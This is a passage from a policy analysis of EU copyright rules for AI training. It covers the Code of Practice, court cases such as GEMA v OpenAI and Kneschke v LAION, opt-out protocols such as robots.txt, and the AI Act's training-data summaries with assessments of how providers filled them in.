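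The final chapter is stricter than the draft on most points. Its definition of piracy sites is also broader in one respect, because it omits the draft's condition that a domain have "no substantial legitimate uses". That condition would have excluded a site that offered enough lawful material alongside the pirated files. The final chapter also adds a recital in which signatories acknowledge that EU copyright law requires prior consent unless an exception applies.

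The exception to this trend is the deletion of the measure on third-party data. Developers can train on collections that another organisation has compiled from the web, so their own crawlers never encounter the opt-outs. The draft would have required developers to ask how the collector had treated robots.txt, though it expressly did not require them to check each work. Under the final chapter, copyright law still applies to such data and an author can still sue, but the Code does not require signatories to make even this basic inquiry.

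### The ministries' complaint of May 2025

Governments also criticised the code while drafters were still working on it. On 30 April 2025 Spain's culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, published a summary of a letter to two members of the Commission. La Moncloa's *Urtasun urges the European Commission to revise the Artificial Intelligence Code* (2025) quotes the letter's main objection, that the third draft reduced providers' obligations to "mere 'reasonable efforts'". Urtasun argued that this would make compliance voluntary and undermine intellectual property law.

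That went too far as a description of the law. The policy duty would have remained binding under the AI Act, and the draft did not change copyright law. The draft also contained firm commitments on paywalls and robots.txt. But Urtasun was right about the practical effect on piracy sites and third-party data. A company that had tried and failed would have met its commitment, and anyone alleging a breach would have had to prove that it could have tried harder.

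A few days later, Italy, Portugal and Spain set out what they wanted instead in their note to fellow ministers, published by the Council of the EU. They described prior authorisation by rights holders as essential, along with the express possibility of opting out. They also asked for clear model contracts, for the Code to match the Copyright Directive, and for training-data summaries to contain identifiers, such as a book's ISBN, so that rights holders could find their works.

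These wishes partly conflict, because an opt-out is unnecessary if every use needs prior authorisation. Under the Copyright Directive, commercial mining requires permission only after the rights holder has opted out, and a code of practice could not have changed that rule. The ministers could fairly demand a stricter Code, but some of what they wanted would have required new copyright law.

*Call to safeguard copyright in AI development backed by most EU countries* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by 13 May the culture ministries of fifteen governments were calling for effective protection and criticising the Code's copyright provisions. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2025) list fewer countries, attributing the information to Hungary, Italy, Portugal and Spain, with oral support from France. Other ministries may have expressed support in ways that the minutes do not record.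 There is also no basis for assuming that the fifteen governments Bertuzzi counted were the same fifteen as in November 2026.

Two months later, the final chapter no longer included the phrase "reasonable efforts". Criticism from ministries and rights holders probably contributed to the change, though the drafters were also hearing from the AI companies. The ministers got an acknowledgement of prior authorisation in a recital, but no new commitment on it.

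Bertuzzi reports that Spain used the May 2025 discussion to urge a revision of the Copyright Directive, as the larger group of fifteen states did in November 2026. He also expected culture ministries to clash with economy ministries. The same conflict could affect the later call, because a government has to reconcile the two ministries' positions before it votes on a law.

### The policy duty and the November demands

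The policy duty meets the demand for continued lawful access for AI companies more fully than the other demands reported in November. A provider can keep mining accessible works under the existing exception as long as it respects opt-outs. The Code specifies fairly precisely which barriers and websites signatories' crawlers must avoid. It does not require signatories to buy a licence for everything else.

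The Act and the Code provide only part of the better enforcement that Hesse attributes to Weimer. Signatories must handle complaints, and all providers need a policy for respecting opt-outs. But under recital 108 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act), the AI Office is supposed to monitor the duty without assessing the training data work by work. An author with a complaint about one book will therefore usually have to pursue it with the company or in court.

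The policy does even less to meet Weimer's demand for more transparency about training data. Signatories disclose how their crawlers behave, which helps website owners decide what to block, but Article 53(1)(c) does not require them to disclose which books, songs or photographs they used.

Hesse says the participating states jointly demand payment for authors, but the policy duty does not require it. The Code leaves existing and future licensing agreements unaffected and does not oblige signatories to conclude any. A company can therefore have a complete written policy and follow all five measures without paying authors.

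## Does the opt-out behind these duties work?

The copyright policy protects authors mainly by making providers respect opt-outs, so it can work only as well as the opt-out does. Opt-outs matter only if Article 4 of the Copyright Directive covers AI training, because otherwise companies need permission even if authors have not objected. If Article 4 does cover training, authors depend on companies' software to find their objections and act on them.

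### Does the exception cover generative AI?

The argument that Article 4 of the Directive covers AI training starts from the Directive's wording, which includes automated analysis that finds patterns, whatever its purpose. Language models learn such patterns, for example which words tend to follow others. The AI Act also requires providers to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if training always fell outside that article.

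Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice, supports this reading, though the judges he advises are free to disagree. He concludes that the exception generally permits the use of protected works to train large language models (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He also finds that the general test for copyright exceptions, which protects the normal exploitation of works, does not require a different interpretation (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

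The best opposing argument is that the exception allows copying only as a means of analysis. A researcher who counts metaphors in ten thousand novels ends up with a table of results and no longer needs the novels. A generative model can retain whole passages and reproduce them, so training can preserve the author's expression as well as extract information about it. Copyright protects expression, and the definition of mining does not mention storing it in a product.

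Opponents can also argue that free training deprives authors of licence fees and so conflicts with the normal exploitation of their works. The competition scholar Schrepel (2026) points out in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar himself assumes that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But the opponents' argument is partly circular, since a company owes a fee only if the exception does not cover its use. Article 4 also lets rights holders who want to sell licences opt out.

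The wording therefore supports using the exception for extracting patterns. The objection is most convincing for passages that a model has memorised. Three court cases address different aspects of the question, but none has settled it yet.

### GEMA v OpenAI

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in favour of GEMA in a dispute over nine song lyrics. According to the judgment's headnotes on Gesetze Bayern, the Bavarian case-law database, the text and data mining exception covers copies that a company makes to build the training dataset. It does not cover copies made in training the model, because these do more than prepare for text and data mining.

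The court treated the lyrics memorised in OpenAI's model as copies in the legal sense. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics its chatbot reproduced. Responsibility can shift to users who provoke such output, but the court found that simple prompts do not shift it.

TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that GEMA won an injunction and an order for disclosure, and that the court left the amount of damages for later. The post describes some of the court's reasoning as helpful and some as unconvincing. The law professor Förster (2026) notes in a lecture that some German scholars agree with the court on memorisation.

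According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges thought the exception so clearly did not apply that they saw no need to ask the Court of Justice. That certainty is hard to defend now that an Advocate General has reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training in general. The two views could still be partly compatible, since a higher court could allow companies to learn patterns from lyrics but forbid them to keep the lyrics themselves.

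The judgment is not final because OpenAI's appeal is pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Bavarian database shows no date for a decision. If the ruling stands, songwriters will not need an opt-out to object to memorised lyrics, because the exception will not cover those copies. GEMA has a separate case pending against the music generator Suno.

### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, sued LAION, a Hamburg association that publishes a free dataset for training image generators. The dataset contains 5.85 billion image links, each paired with a description, but not the images themselves. To build it, LAION took links and descriptions from an American dataset, downloaded the pictures, used software to check how well each description matched its picture, and discarded the poor matches. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded a preview of one of Kneschke's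 photographs from a picture agency's website, whose terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

Kneschke lost in the Hamburg Regional Court in September 2024 and in the Higher Regional Court in December 2025. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release, sets out the appeal court's reasoning. LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but two exceptions each justified the copy:

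- Under the general mining exception, comparing a picture with its description is itself an automated analysis. The court therefore did not have to decide whether later training of image generators is also text and data mining. The agency's ban did not count as an opt-out, because Kneschke had not shown that software could read it in 2021.
- Under the research exception, LAION qualified as a non-commercial research organisation, even though AI companies can also use its dataset.

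The second reason matters more for opt-outs. Rights holders cannot opt out of the research exception, so even a readable opt-out would not have helped Kneschke. But LAION's exception does not cover commercial companies that use its dataset. The dataset contains only links, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them itself, and it must respect any opt-outs unless it qualifies for a research exception of its own.

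The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case on 3 September 2026 (Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training*, 2026). Zeitgeistish, a small news site, expects the ruling on 17 December (*Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026). The judges may not settle the wider dispute, because they could rule only on LAION's comparison of pictures and descriptions, as the appeal court did, or refer questions of EU law to the European Court of Justice.

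### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI at the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg concerns Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of web portals. The company accuses Google of using its articles to train the models behind the chatbot Gemini, and of reproducing them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the special right of press publishers, and confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles.

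*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) discusses an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-metre pool, which the article had not mentioned. Rijo reports that Szpunar thinks the answer probably did not infringe the publisher's right.

Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, seventeen days before the ministers' call. He advises the Court not to answer the questions about training. He argues that no evidence shows Google trained on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of press publications, the only use the publishers' right covers. He still discusses training for completeness, but warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional.

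He wants the Court to focus on chatbots that retrieve an article from the web to answer a question. In his view, this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got around a paywall or similar barrier. An answer may freely use the article's facts, but it can also infringe if it reuses the article's expression so recognisably that readers no longer need the original.

The judges have begun deliberating. If they follow Szpunar, they may say nothing about training. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, considers the case an awkward one for deciding such large questions. Writing for the society in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urge the Court to be cautious.

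Governments that want certainty about Article 4 therefore cannot count on these cases to provide it soon. That is a good argument for new legislation, but it does not help decide which reading to adopt.

### What counts as machine-readable?

If the exception does cover training, the next difficulty is the form of the opt-out. Under German law, an opt-out for works available online is valid only if it is machine-readable. The Hamburg appeal court required that automated systems be able to reliably find, interpret and apply the opt-out, as the law firm Garrigues explains. This is stricter than requiring text that software can read, since software can read any text on a website. The Wolters Kluwer blog post *LAION Round 2* calls this standard "machine-actionable".

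The reason is that a company that downloads billions of files cannot have lawyers read every website's terms. LAION argued that software must be able to locate and classify a restriction without risk of misinterpretation. Taken literally, that standard is too strict, because even lawyers misread contracts, and excusing companies whenever their software might make a mistake would reward them for using bad software.

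The court judged the agency's wording by the technology of late 2021, before ChatGPT. Today's language models can easily recognise that a sentence forbids bots. A court could therefore find the same wording machine-readable for a download in 2026, especially since the Directive's recitals mention terms and conditions as a possible form of opt-out. But photographers cannot know in advance whether a court will find that the software of a given year could read their wording. A standard signal avoids this problem, which is why the dispute has moved from legal wording to technical protocols.

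### How robots.txt works

The most widely known signal is robots.txt, the file that signatories of the Code of Practice promise to obey. It works in five steps:

1. The website's owner puts a plain text file with this name at the top level of the site.
2. In the file, the owner names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each should avoid. An asterisk stands for all crawlers, and a single slash for the whole site.
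3. A cooperative crawler requests the file before it collects other pages. It looks for rules under its own name, or else for the general rules.
4. The crawler compares the address of each page with the rules and either downloads the page or skips it.
5. The company stores the downloaded pages and may use them for training. The rules do not travel with the pages.

A crawler that skips the third step of this process gets the same pages as any other visitor, unless the owner also blocks it with a firewall or a login. To exclude a particular crawler, the owner also needs to know its name. A general ban would keep out unknown crawlers that cooperate, but it would also turn away search engines.

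In its basic form, robots.txt controls where crawlers go, but not what companies do with the pages. This is a problem when a company collects pages for several purposes. Schrepel reports Szpunar's observation that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. Schrepel goes further, arguing that a newspaper that blocks the bots risks losing most of its readers, while the chatbot can use another newspaper. On this account, many publishers would lose too much by using their right to refuse.

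A new signal could reduce this problem for training. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a signal that lets publishers object specifically to AI training (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal. The four companies have given different dates for honouring the signal, and publishers will depend on the companies' goodwill, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

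The companies support the signal voluntarily, but in the EU they need permission regardless of what they have promised if Article 4 applies and a court considers the signal a valid opt-out. The four announcements help publishers prove that software can read and apply the signal. They may have less effect on retrieval, the practice at issue in *Like Company*, because an objection to training does not obviously cover a chatbot that looks up an article to answer a question.

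### Copies elsewhere and late opt-outs

Under the Copyright Directive, an opt-out applies to a work, but a robots.txt file covers only a web address. Suppose a novelist blocks AI crawlers on her own website, but a reviewer posts a long extract on a blog, a school puts a chapter online, and a fan uploads the whole book to a forum. A crawler that visits the forum checks only the forum's robots.txt, which may not block it. If it doesn't, the novel can enter the dataset even though the crawler complied with every robots.txt file it checked.

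The novelist can argue that her opt-out covers every copy, because the Directive lets her reserve the use of the *work*. The company will reply that its software could not read an objection on a site it never visited. Courts have not yet settled this. If the fan had no right to upload the book, the novelist can also argue that the copy was not lawfully accessible, so the exception does not apply and she needs no opt-out. That argument does not help with the reviewer's extract or the school's chapter if the reviewer and the school used them lawfully.

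Authors often do not control even the original website. Kneschke's photograph was on his agency's site, so the agency chose the opt-out wording that later failed in court. A journalist depends on the newspaper in the same way, and a songwriter on whoever publishes the lyrics.

The opt-out also has a gap when an author objects after a model has been trained. The company can remove the work from its dataset and leave it out of the next model, but the existing model contains no separate file of the work to delete. During training, each work slightly changes many of the model's internal numbers, and thousands of other works change the same numbers. To remove the work's influence reliably, the company would have to train the model again without it, which is very expensive for a large model.

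The law does not clearly require companies to honour an opt-out made after they downloaded a work. In the Hamburg case, the court asked whether the opt-out was readable when LAION downloaded the picture. A later objection does not make a lawful download unlawful, although the company may keep the copy only as long as it needs it for mining. An author who first heard of AI training in 2023 could therefore do little about models already trained on lawfully mined copies. The Munich ruling helps some of these authors, since memorised passages would infringe copyright regardless of any opt-out. It does not help those whose work shaped a model's style but left no recognisable text in it.

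### Attaching the opt-out to the work

Several protocols are designed to keep the opt-out attached to the work. Picture agencies can write it into a photograph's metadata, using standards such as IPTC PLUS. C2PA, a standard for recording where a file comes from, can also include an opt-out. But many websites strip metadata when users upload a picture, and a screenshot contains none of it.

An opt-out can also be tied to an identifier for the work itself. A book's ISBN identifies an edition but does not appear in every extract. Software can also calculate a code from a file's content and compare it with the codes of works whose owners have opted out. TDM·AI, a protocol designed for Article 4 opt-outs, links opt-outs to such codes. A code can identify a copy on an unknown website, even without metadata, but it works less well for short extracts, translations and heavily edited pictures. The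 company also has to download a file before it can calculate the code, so the check can keep a work out of training but cannot prevent the first copy.

A central register would solve the separate problem of where to look for opt-outs. Rights holders would record them once, and companies would check a single database. Parliament's drafters proposed that the EU's intellectual property office manage such a register. *Key Issues* (2026), the position of the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons on the Commission's copyright consultation, also calls for an EU register, along with an opt-out standard.

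| Method | What the opt-out is attached to | Works for copies on other sites? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt and signals added to it | A website or part of it | No | The author may not control the site |
| Metadata | A file | Yes, if the metadata survives | Easy to remove, often by accident |
| Content codes | The content itself | Often | Extracts and altered copies; needs a download first |
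| Central register | An entry for a work | Only together with an identifier | False claims and missing entries |

As the table suggests, a register needs identifiers to be useful, because an entry titled "Untitled, 2019" would not help a company recognise the photograph. The office would also have to deal with people who register works they do not own, and with disputes between authors and publishers over who may opt out. Registration could not become a condition of copyright, because international copyright law forbids making protection depend on formalities. If authors may also opt out elsewhere, companies will have to look beyond the register. Even so, a register combined with content codes seems the most promising of these methods, because it would protect authors who have no website.

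### Too many signals and no agreed list

Publishers now face a confusing choice of protocols. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the press-technology organisation IPTC, recommends thirteen techniques for expressing an opt-out. A large newspaper can implement all of them, but a freelance illustrator is unlikely to manage more than one or two, and may pick ones that crawlers ignore.

The protocols also differ in what they let a publisher refuse. Content Signals, which the internet company Cloudflare launched in September 2025, separates training, use as input to an AI system, and search. Really Simple Licensing, from a group of mainly American publishers, adds licence terms and a broader category covering all automated processing. The Internet Engineering Task Force has been trying to agree on a common vocabulary. By December 2025 its draft defined only two terms, and neither was close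 to consensus, according to a Wolters Kluwer post by one of the draft's editors. The editor also warns that, without open standards, opt-outs could give rise to intermediaries that charge for access to the web.

The European Commission wants to create a list of accepted protocols for reserving rights. Open Future quotes the Commission's explanation that the list is meant to support the Code's copyright chapter and the AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy. The Commission first asked for views on the technical feasibility and use of different methods. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, it planned follow-up workshops to reach general agreement, with the Code's signatories invited by default. It also planned to review the list at least every two years.

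The consultation evaluated seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, a summary by the picture agencies' association CEPIC. In October 2026, Creative Commons still saw no agreed standard.

A list would help both sides. Photographers would know which signals to use, and companies could no longer claim that they had never heard of them. But because the list needs general agreement, either AI companies or rights holders could delay it. It also would not bind courts, so a judge could still accept a form of opt-out that the Commission had left out.

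### Do crawlers obey?

A common protocol helps only if companies follow it. Creative Commons complains of "no respect for existing tools", such as robots.txt, but its short position paper gives no figures. IPTC measures the share of websites whose robots.txt blocks each known AI crawler, which shows how many publishers object but not whether the crawlers comply.

To measure whether crawlers obey robots.txt, a researcher would choose a sample of websites, block certain crawlers in that file and then search the server logs for forbidden visits. Even a careful test misses some breaches. A crawler can pretend to be an ordinary browser, so that its visit looks like a human reader's. A company may also get the same pages from a dataset that someone else compiled, without visiting the site. An apparent breach may also be only a delay, if the crawler is still using an older copy of robots.txt.

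The logs also record only visits, so neither a forbidden visit nor a clean log proves whether a page was used in training. A general compliance rate would therefore measure how crawlers behave, but a novelist could not learn from it what had happened to her book. That would require comparing opt-outs with the training data, which normally only the company can see, along with a public authority or court if it asks. The demand for verifiable opt-outs is most justified here, because a better signal would make an author's wishes clearer to the company but would not let her check the result.

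### Better opt-outs or prior consent?

One response is to keep the exception and repair the opt-out. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the EU's system as a compromise in which companies do not need a licence for every item and creators keep control over their works. He accepts that the system works only with clear rules on valid opt-outs, so he calls for standard, machine-readable ones. He also argues that creators can be protected after the training stage, because copyright still applies when a model produces infringing output. However, copyright does not protect them from output that competes with their work without copying it.

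The alternative to an opt-out is to require companies to ask first. Italy, Portugal and Spain called prior authorisation essential in 2025, and GESAC objects to training without it. Prior consent would remove several of the problems described above. An author's silence would no longer count as permission. The novelist would not have to find every copy of her book, because the company would need permission for each copy it used. Late opt-outs would matter less, since the company would not be allowed to train on her book until she agreed.

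Requiring consent would also be difficult, because much of the web consists of forum posts, old photographs and anonymous texts whose owners nobody can trace. Schrepel notes that Szpunar also expects individual licensing to carry considerable transaction costs. Large companies could bear these costs more easily than small ones, and could license the archives of big publishers first. A consent rule might therefore strengthen the largest AI companies and publishers. Collecting societies could reduce the cost by licensing many works together, but they would need authority to act for authors who have never joined.

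A consent rule would not make training any more visible either. A company willing to ignore an opt-out could also train without permission, and the author would find it just as hard to prove. But if she did prove that the company had used her work, it would have to produce a licence, whereas today it can reply that she had not opted out, or had done so too late or in the wrong format.

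## What does the public summary of training data show, and what does it leave out?

An author can't check whether an AI company respected her opt-out unless she knows what it trained on. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of the training data, but a provider can complete the official template without naming a single book, song or picture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also left out some of the information the template requires.

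### What the law asks for

Recital 107 of the AI Act says the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights, while taking account of the provider's need to protect trade secrets. The recital therefore calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" in scope rather than "technically detailed". For example, the summary could list the main datasets and describe the other sources in prose.

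On 24 July 2025, the European Commission published a form for the summary in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission argues that it could not require details of specific works, because the Act asks for "just a 'summary'". That seems right, since a summary can cover every type of source without listing what each one contains. Anyone who wants a list of works therefore needs a change in the law.

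The template is mandatory, unlike the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It covers all data used at every stage of training, whether or not copyright protects it. The mandatory fields exclude material that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from it. A publisher that complains about articles a chatbot retrieved, as Like Company did, may therefore find nothing useful in the summary.

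### The template, field by field

The opening part identifies the provider, the model, any earlier model it builds on, and the date it reached the EU market. The provider then ticks the types of content it used and a size range for each. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The upper end of the middle range is 10,000 times its lower end. For images, the ranges divide at 1 million and 1 billion, and for audio and video, at 10,000 and 1 million hours. The provider also describes the content in general terms, such as fiction or press articles, and gives its languages and the date of the newest data.

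The main part deals with sources, and the required detail varies a great deal between them:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets that others compiled | Name and link for each "large" dataset, a general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of content |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
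| Websites that the provider crawled | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of content and site, and a list of the top domains |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data, which other AI models generated | Names of the models if they are on the market, information about any others |
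| Anything else, such as books the provider scanned | A description in prose |

The European Commission attributes the differences to the need to protect trade secrets. Naming public datasets reveals less because they are already public. For licensed data, a yes or no is enough because the rights holders signed the contract and know about it. This reasoning works for a record company that licenses its own catalogue, but less well for a novelist whose publisher signed the licence, since she may never have seen it.

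For crawled websites, the provider must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The list gives the main domain, such as example.com, not the individual pages.

In the last part, on data processing, the provider must describe how it respected opt-outs, including which protocols it honoured, and its general measures for removing illegal content. The European Commission encourages providers to add a summary of their copyright policy if they have made one public.

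A provider must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model further on data that changes the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. As with the copyright policy, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model reports only the data it added.

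The deadline of 2 August 2027 also applies to the summaries for models from before August 2025. If the provider of such a model can't find some of the information, or could find it only with disproportionate effort, it may leave that information out but must state and justify the gap. Summaries for these older models may therefore stay incomplete even after the deadline.

### A worked example: one million websites

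A large provider that trains on content crawled from one million domains must list the top tenth by volume, which is 100,000 domains, and can leave out the other 900,000. A small firm must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so with the same million domains it would list 1,000. The 5% figure applies only to small firms that crawl fewer than 20,000 domains.

The scope of the 10% rule caused confusion soon after the template appeared, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. The template refers to the top 10% "of all domain names", so the better reading is that the 10% is a share of the number of domains. A provider might instead read the rule as covering only the biggest sites that together supplied a tenth of the content, which could be a few dozen.

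Suppose an illustrator shows sixty drawings on her small website. Because the ranking depends on volume, her site might come 400,000th, far below the cut-off. The company may have copied all sixty drawings even if her domain isn't on the list, because its absence shows only that her site was not among the largest sources.

The other fields help her a little. She learns the crawler's name, so she can block it from now on. If she can get her site's visitor records, she can search them for that name during the collection period, though a visit would not prove that the provider trained on her site's content. She can also compare the collection period with the date of her opt-out and check whether the provider honours the protocol she used.

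If she shows her work on a big portfolio platform instead, the platform's domain is probably on the list. But thousands of artists share that domain, and the list does not show whose pages the crawler visited.

Her drawings may also have reached the company through a dataset that someone else compiled. The best-known example is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages released in dated versions. Under the template, it counts as a public dataset, so the provider names the archive but doesn't have to list the websites in it. If the provider also gives the version, she or someone helping her can search that version for her domain.

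Whether a novelist can tell from the summary that her book was used for training depends on how the provider got it. Her chances are best if the book is in a large public dataset, because she can follow the summary's link to the dataset and look for the title. Finding it would be strong evidence that the provider used the book, but not proof, because the provider may have used only part of the dataset.

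A provider has to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type that the provider used. The more public data a provider uses, the larger the datasets it can leave unnamed. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion. A collection of 200,000 novels, at 130,000 tokens each, comes to 26 billion tokens, so the provider may describe it in general terms without naming it. If the provider had used only 500 billion tokens of public text, the threshold would have been 15 billion and it would have had to name the same collection.

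If the company licensed the novelist's book from her publisher, she learns only that the company has licensed text from someone. If the company bought a private collection, she learns the collection's name only if it is publicly known. If the company scanned a printed copy, the summary needs only a sentence about scanned books.

The Commission's *General FAQ* is more optimistic, saying the summary should help rights holders assess how far a provider met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. A newspaper with a large website can realistically do this by comparing the domain list with its own opt-out. The illustrator and the novelist can use the summary mostly as a guide to where to look next.

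### How many summaries exist

The big companies were slow to publish their summaries. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers were releasing models without meeting even the template's reduced standard. The following month, for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They did find four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but did not mention the AI Act.

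Most of the big companies published their summaries around 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's enforcement powers began. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Two of the three researchers belong to this research group. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. The list includes Meta, even though the company refused to sign the Code, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and MiniMax.

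The list also includes 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the group found none. The count is preliminary, and at least one entry is doubtful. The group lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) includes it in the model family it covers. The mistake is understandable, since the group complains that summaries are very hard to find and that it is often unclear which models they cover.

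### What the summaries disclose

Google's summary, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) show how the largest developers fill in the template for three leading models.

| Field | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | None named |
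| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | A link to a list of crawlers |
| Collection period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Only a "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025 |
| Top domains | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com | Kinds of site, such as educational and legal |
| Opt-outs | robots.txt rules for GPTBot | robots.txt "where appropriate" | robots.txt, and a separate Google control for AI training |
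| Published | The day before release | On the day of release | July 2026, for a model released in November 2025 |

The row on top domains matters most to website owners, but none of the three companies names a site in it. The instruction in the field asks for a list of domain names and specifies the format, although the companies could point out that the Commission speaks of a summary "in a summarised narrative form". A site owner cannot learn from a description such as Anthropic's "math sites" whether a crawler took content from their site.

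The summaries also have smaller gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give the version of Common Crawl, so nobody can check which pages they used. OpenAI gives a collection period that begins more than two years before the company was founded, and doesn't explain why. The template offers two boxes for licences, yes and no. OpenAI added a third, "Other", ticked it, and wrote that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

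The summaries contain some facts that rights holders can use. Anthropic discloses that part of its data comes from physical texts it acquired, so a novelist's book may be in the data even if it was never online. OpenAI ticks the highest range for audio, more than a million hours, and describes conversational, narrated and instructional recordings. It doesn't mention music, but its description isn't exhaustive, so a songwriter can't rule out that music was included. OpenAI also says it uses a US government list of piracy markets to filter out infringing sites. The Code refers to sites that courts and authorities in Europe have recognised as infringing, so a rights holder could ask OpenAI whether it checks those as well.

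### How good are they?

The AI Accountability Lab still uses a method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed for grading the summaries. It divides the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives contact details. An evaluator awards one point, half a point or nothing for each, and important fields count for more. The results produce two grades. "Transparency" measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. "Usefulness" measures whether people can find it, understand it and act on it.

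Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, did best in the January assessment, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document did worst, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained on public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

By August, the average grade was about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that named the specific websites it crawled, and it accused most providers of "trying to box-tick their way out" of the duty.

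AI Accountability Lab's later table of scores, *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, covers 64 summaries. Only 11 got a B+ or better for usefulness, and none of those came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Mistral. On scraped data, OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 each scored 24 out of 100 for usefulness, and Google's scored 39. Four summaries scored 100 on the same measure, including Adobe's for its image generator Firefly and NVIDIA's for its Nemotron models. So a company can apparently give usable information about crawled sites and still run a commercial business.

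These grades don't establish whether a provider complied with the law, because the researchers count optional fields as if they were mandatory, and a compliant provider can lose points. The researchers also chose the weights themselves, and a second person checked the first one's scores instead of grading independently. A company with little to disclose can also do well. Bria AI, which reports that it trains only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness in January, partly because the template requires so little information about licences. These limitations don't excuse a missing domain list, which the template requires.

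### Would fuller summaries satisfy the ministers?

The Commission could meet part of Weimer's demand for more transparency without a new law by making providers fill in the whole template. The AI Office can require corrections, and it is already investigating the summaries, according to a Euractiv report that the AI Accountability Lab cites. A complete list of the top domains would help newspapers, photo agencies and other owners of large sites.

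The summary would do little for an illustrator whose site falls below the cut-off, or for a novelist whose book is in an unnamed collection. The Commission could lower the thresholds, since it wrote the template and has reserved the right to review it. Open Future, which had proposed its own template, argues in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission kept the proposal's categories but required less detail. Open Future had wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. Such figures would help researchers more than authors, because a novelist would gain little from knowing what share of the data was fiction.

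Parliament wants itemised lists of the protected works a company used, which would go much further than a summary. Italy, Portugal and Spain asked for something similar in 2025. The difference between a better summary and a full list matters because providers' best arguments are against the full list.

### The case against listing every work

The companies' first concern is trade secrets. Developers can buy similar chips and read the same research papers, so the choice of training data is one of the main ways to make a model better than its rivals. Finding a good mixture of data takes many expensive experiments. If a company has to publish that mixture, competitors can copy it without paying for the experiments, even if they sell nothing in the EU and publish nothing themselves. A court can't undo the harm, because information put online is no longer secret. Lawmakers accepted this concern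 in principle when they included the need to protect trade secrets in recital 107.

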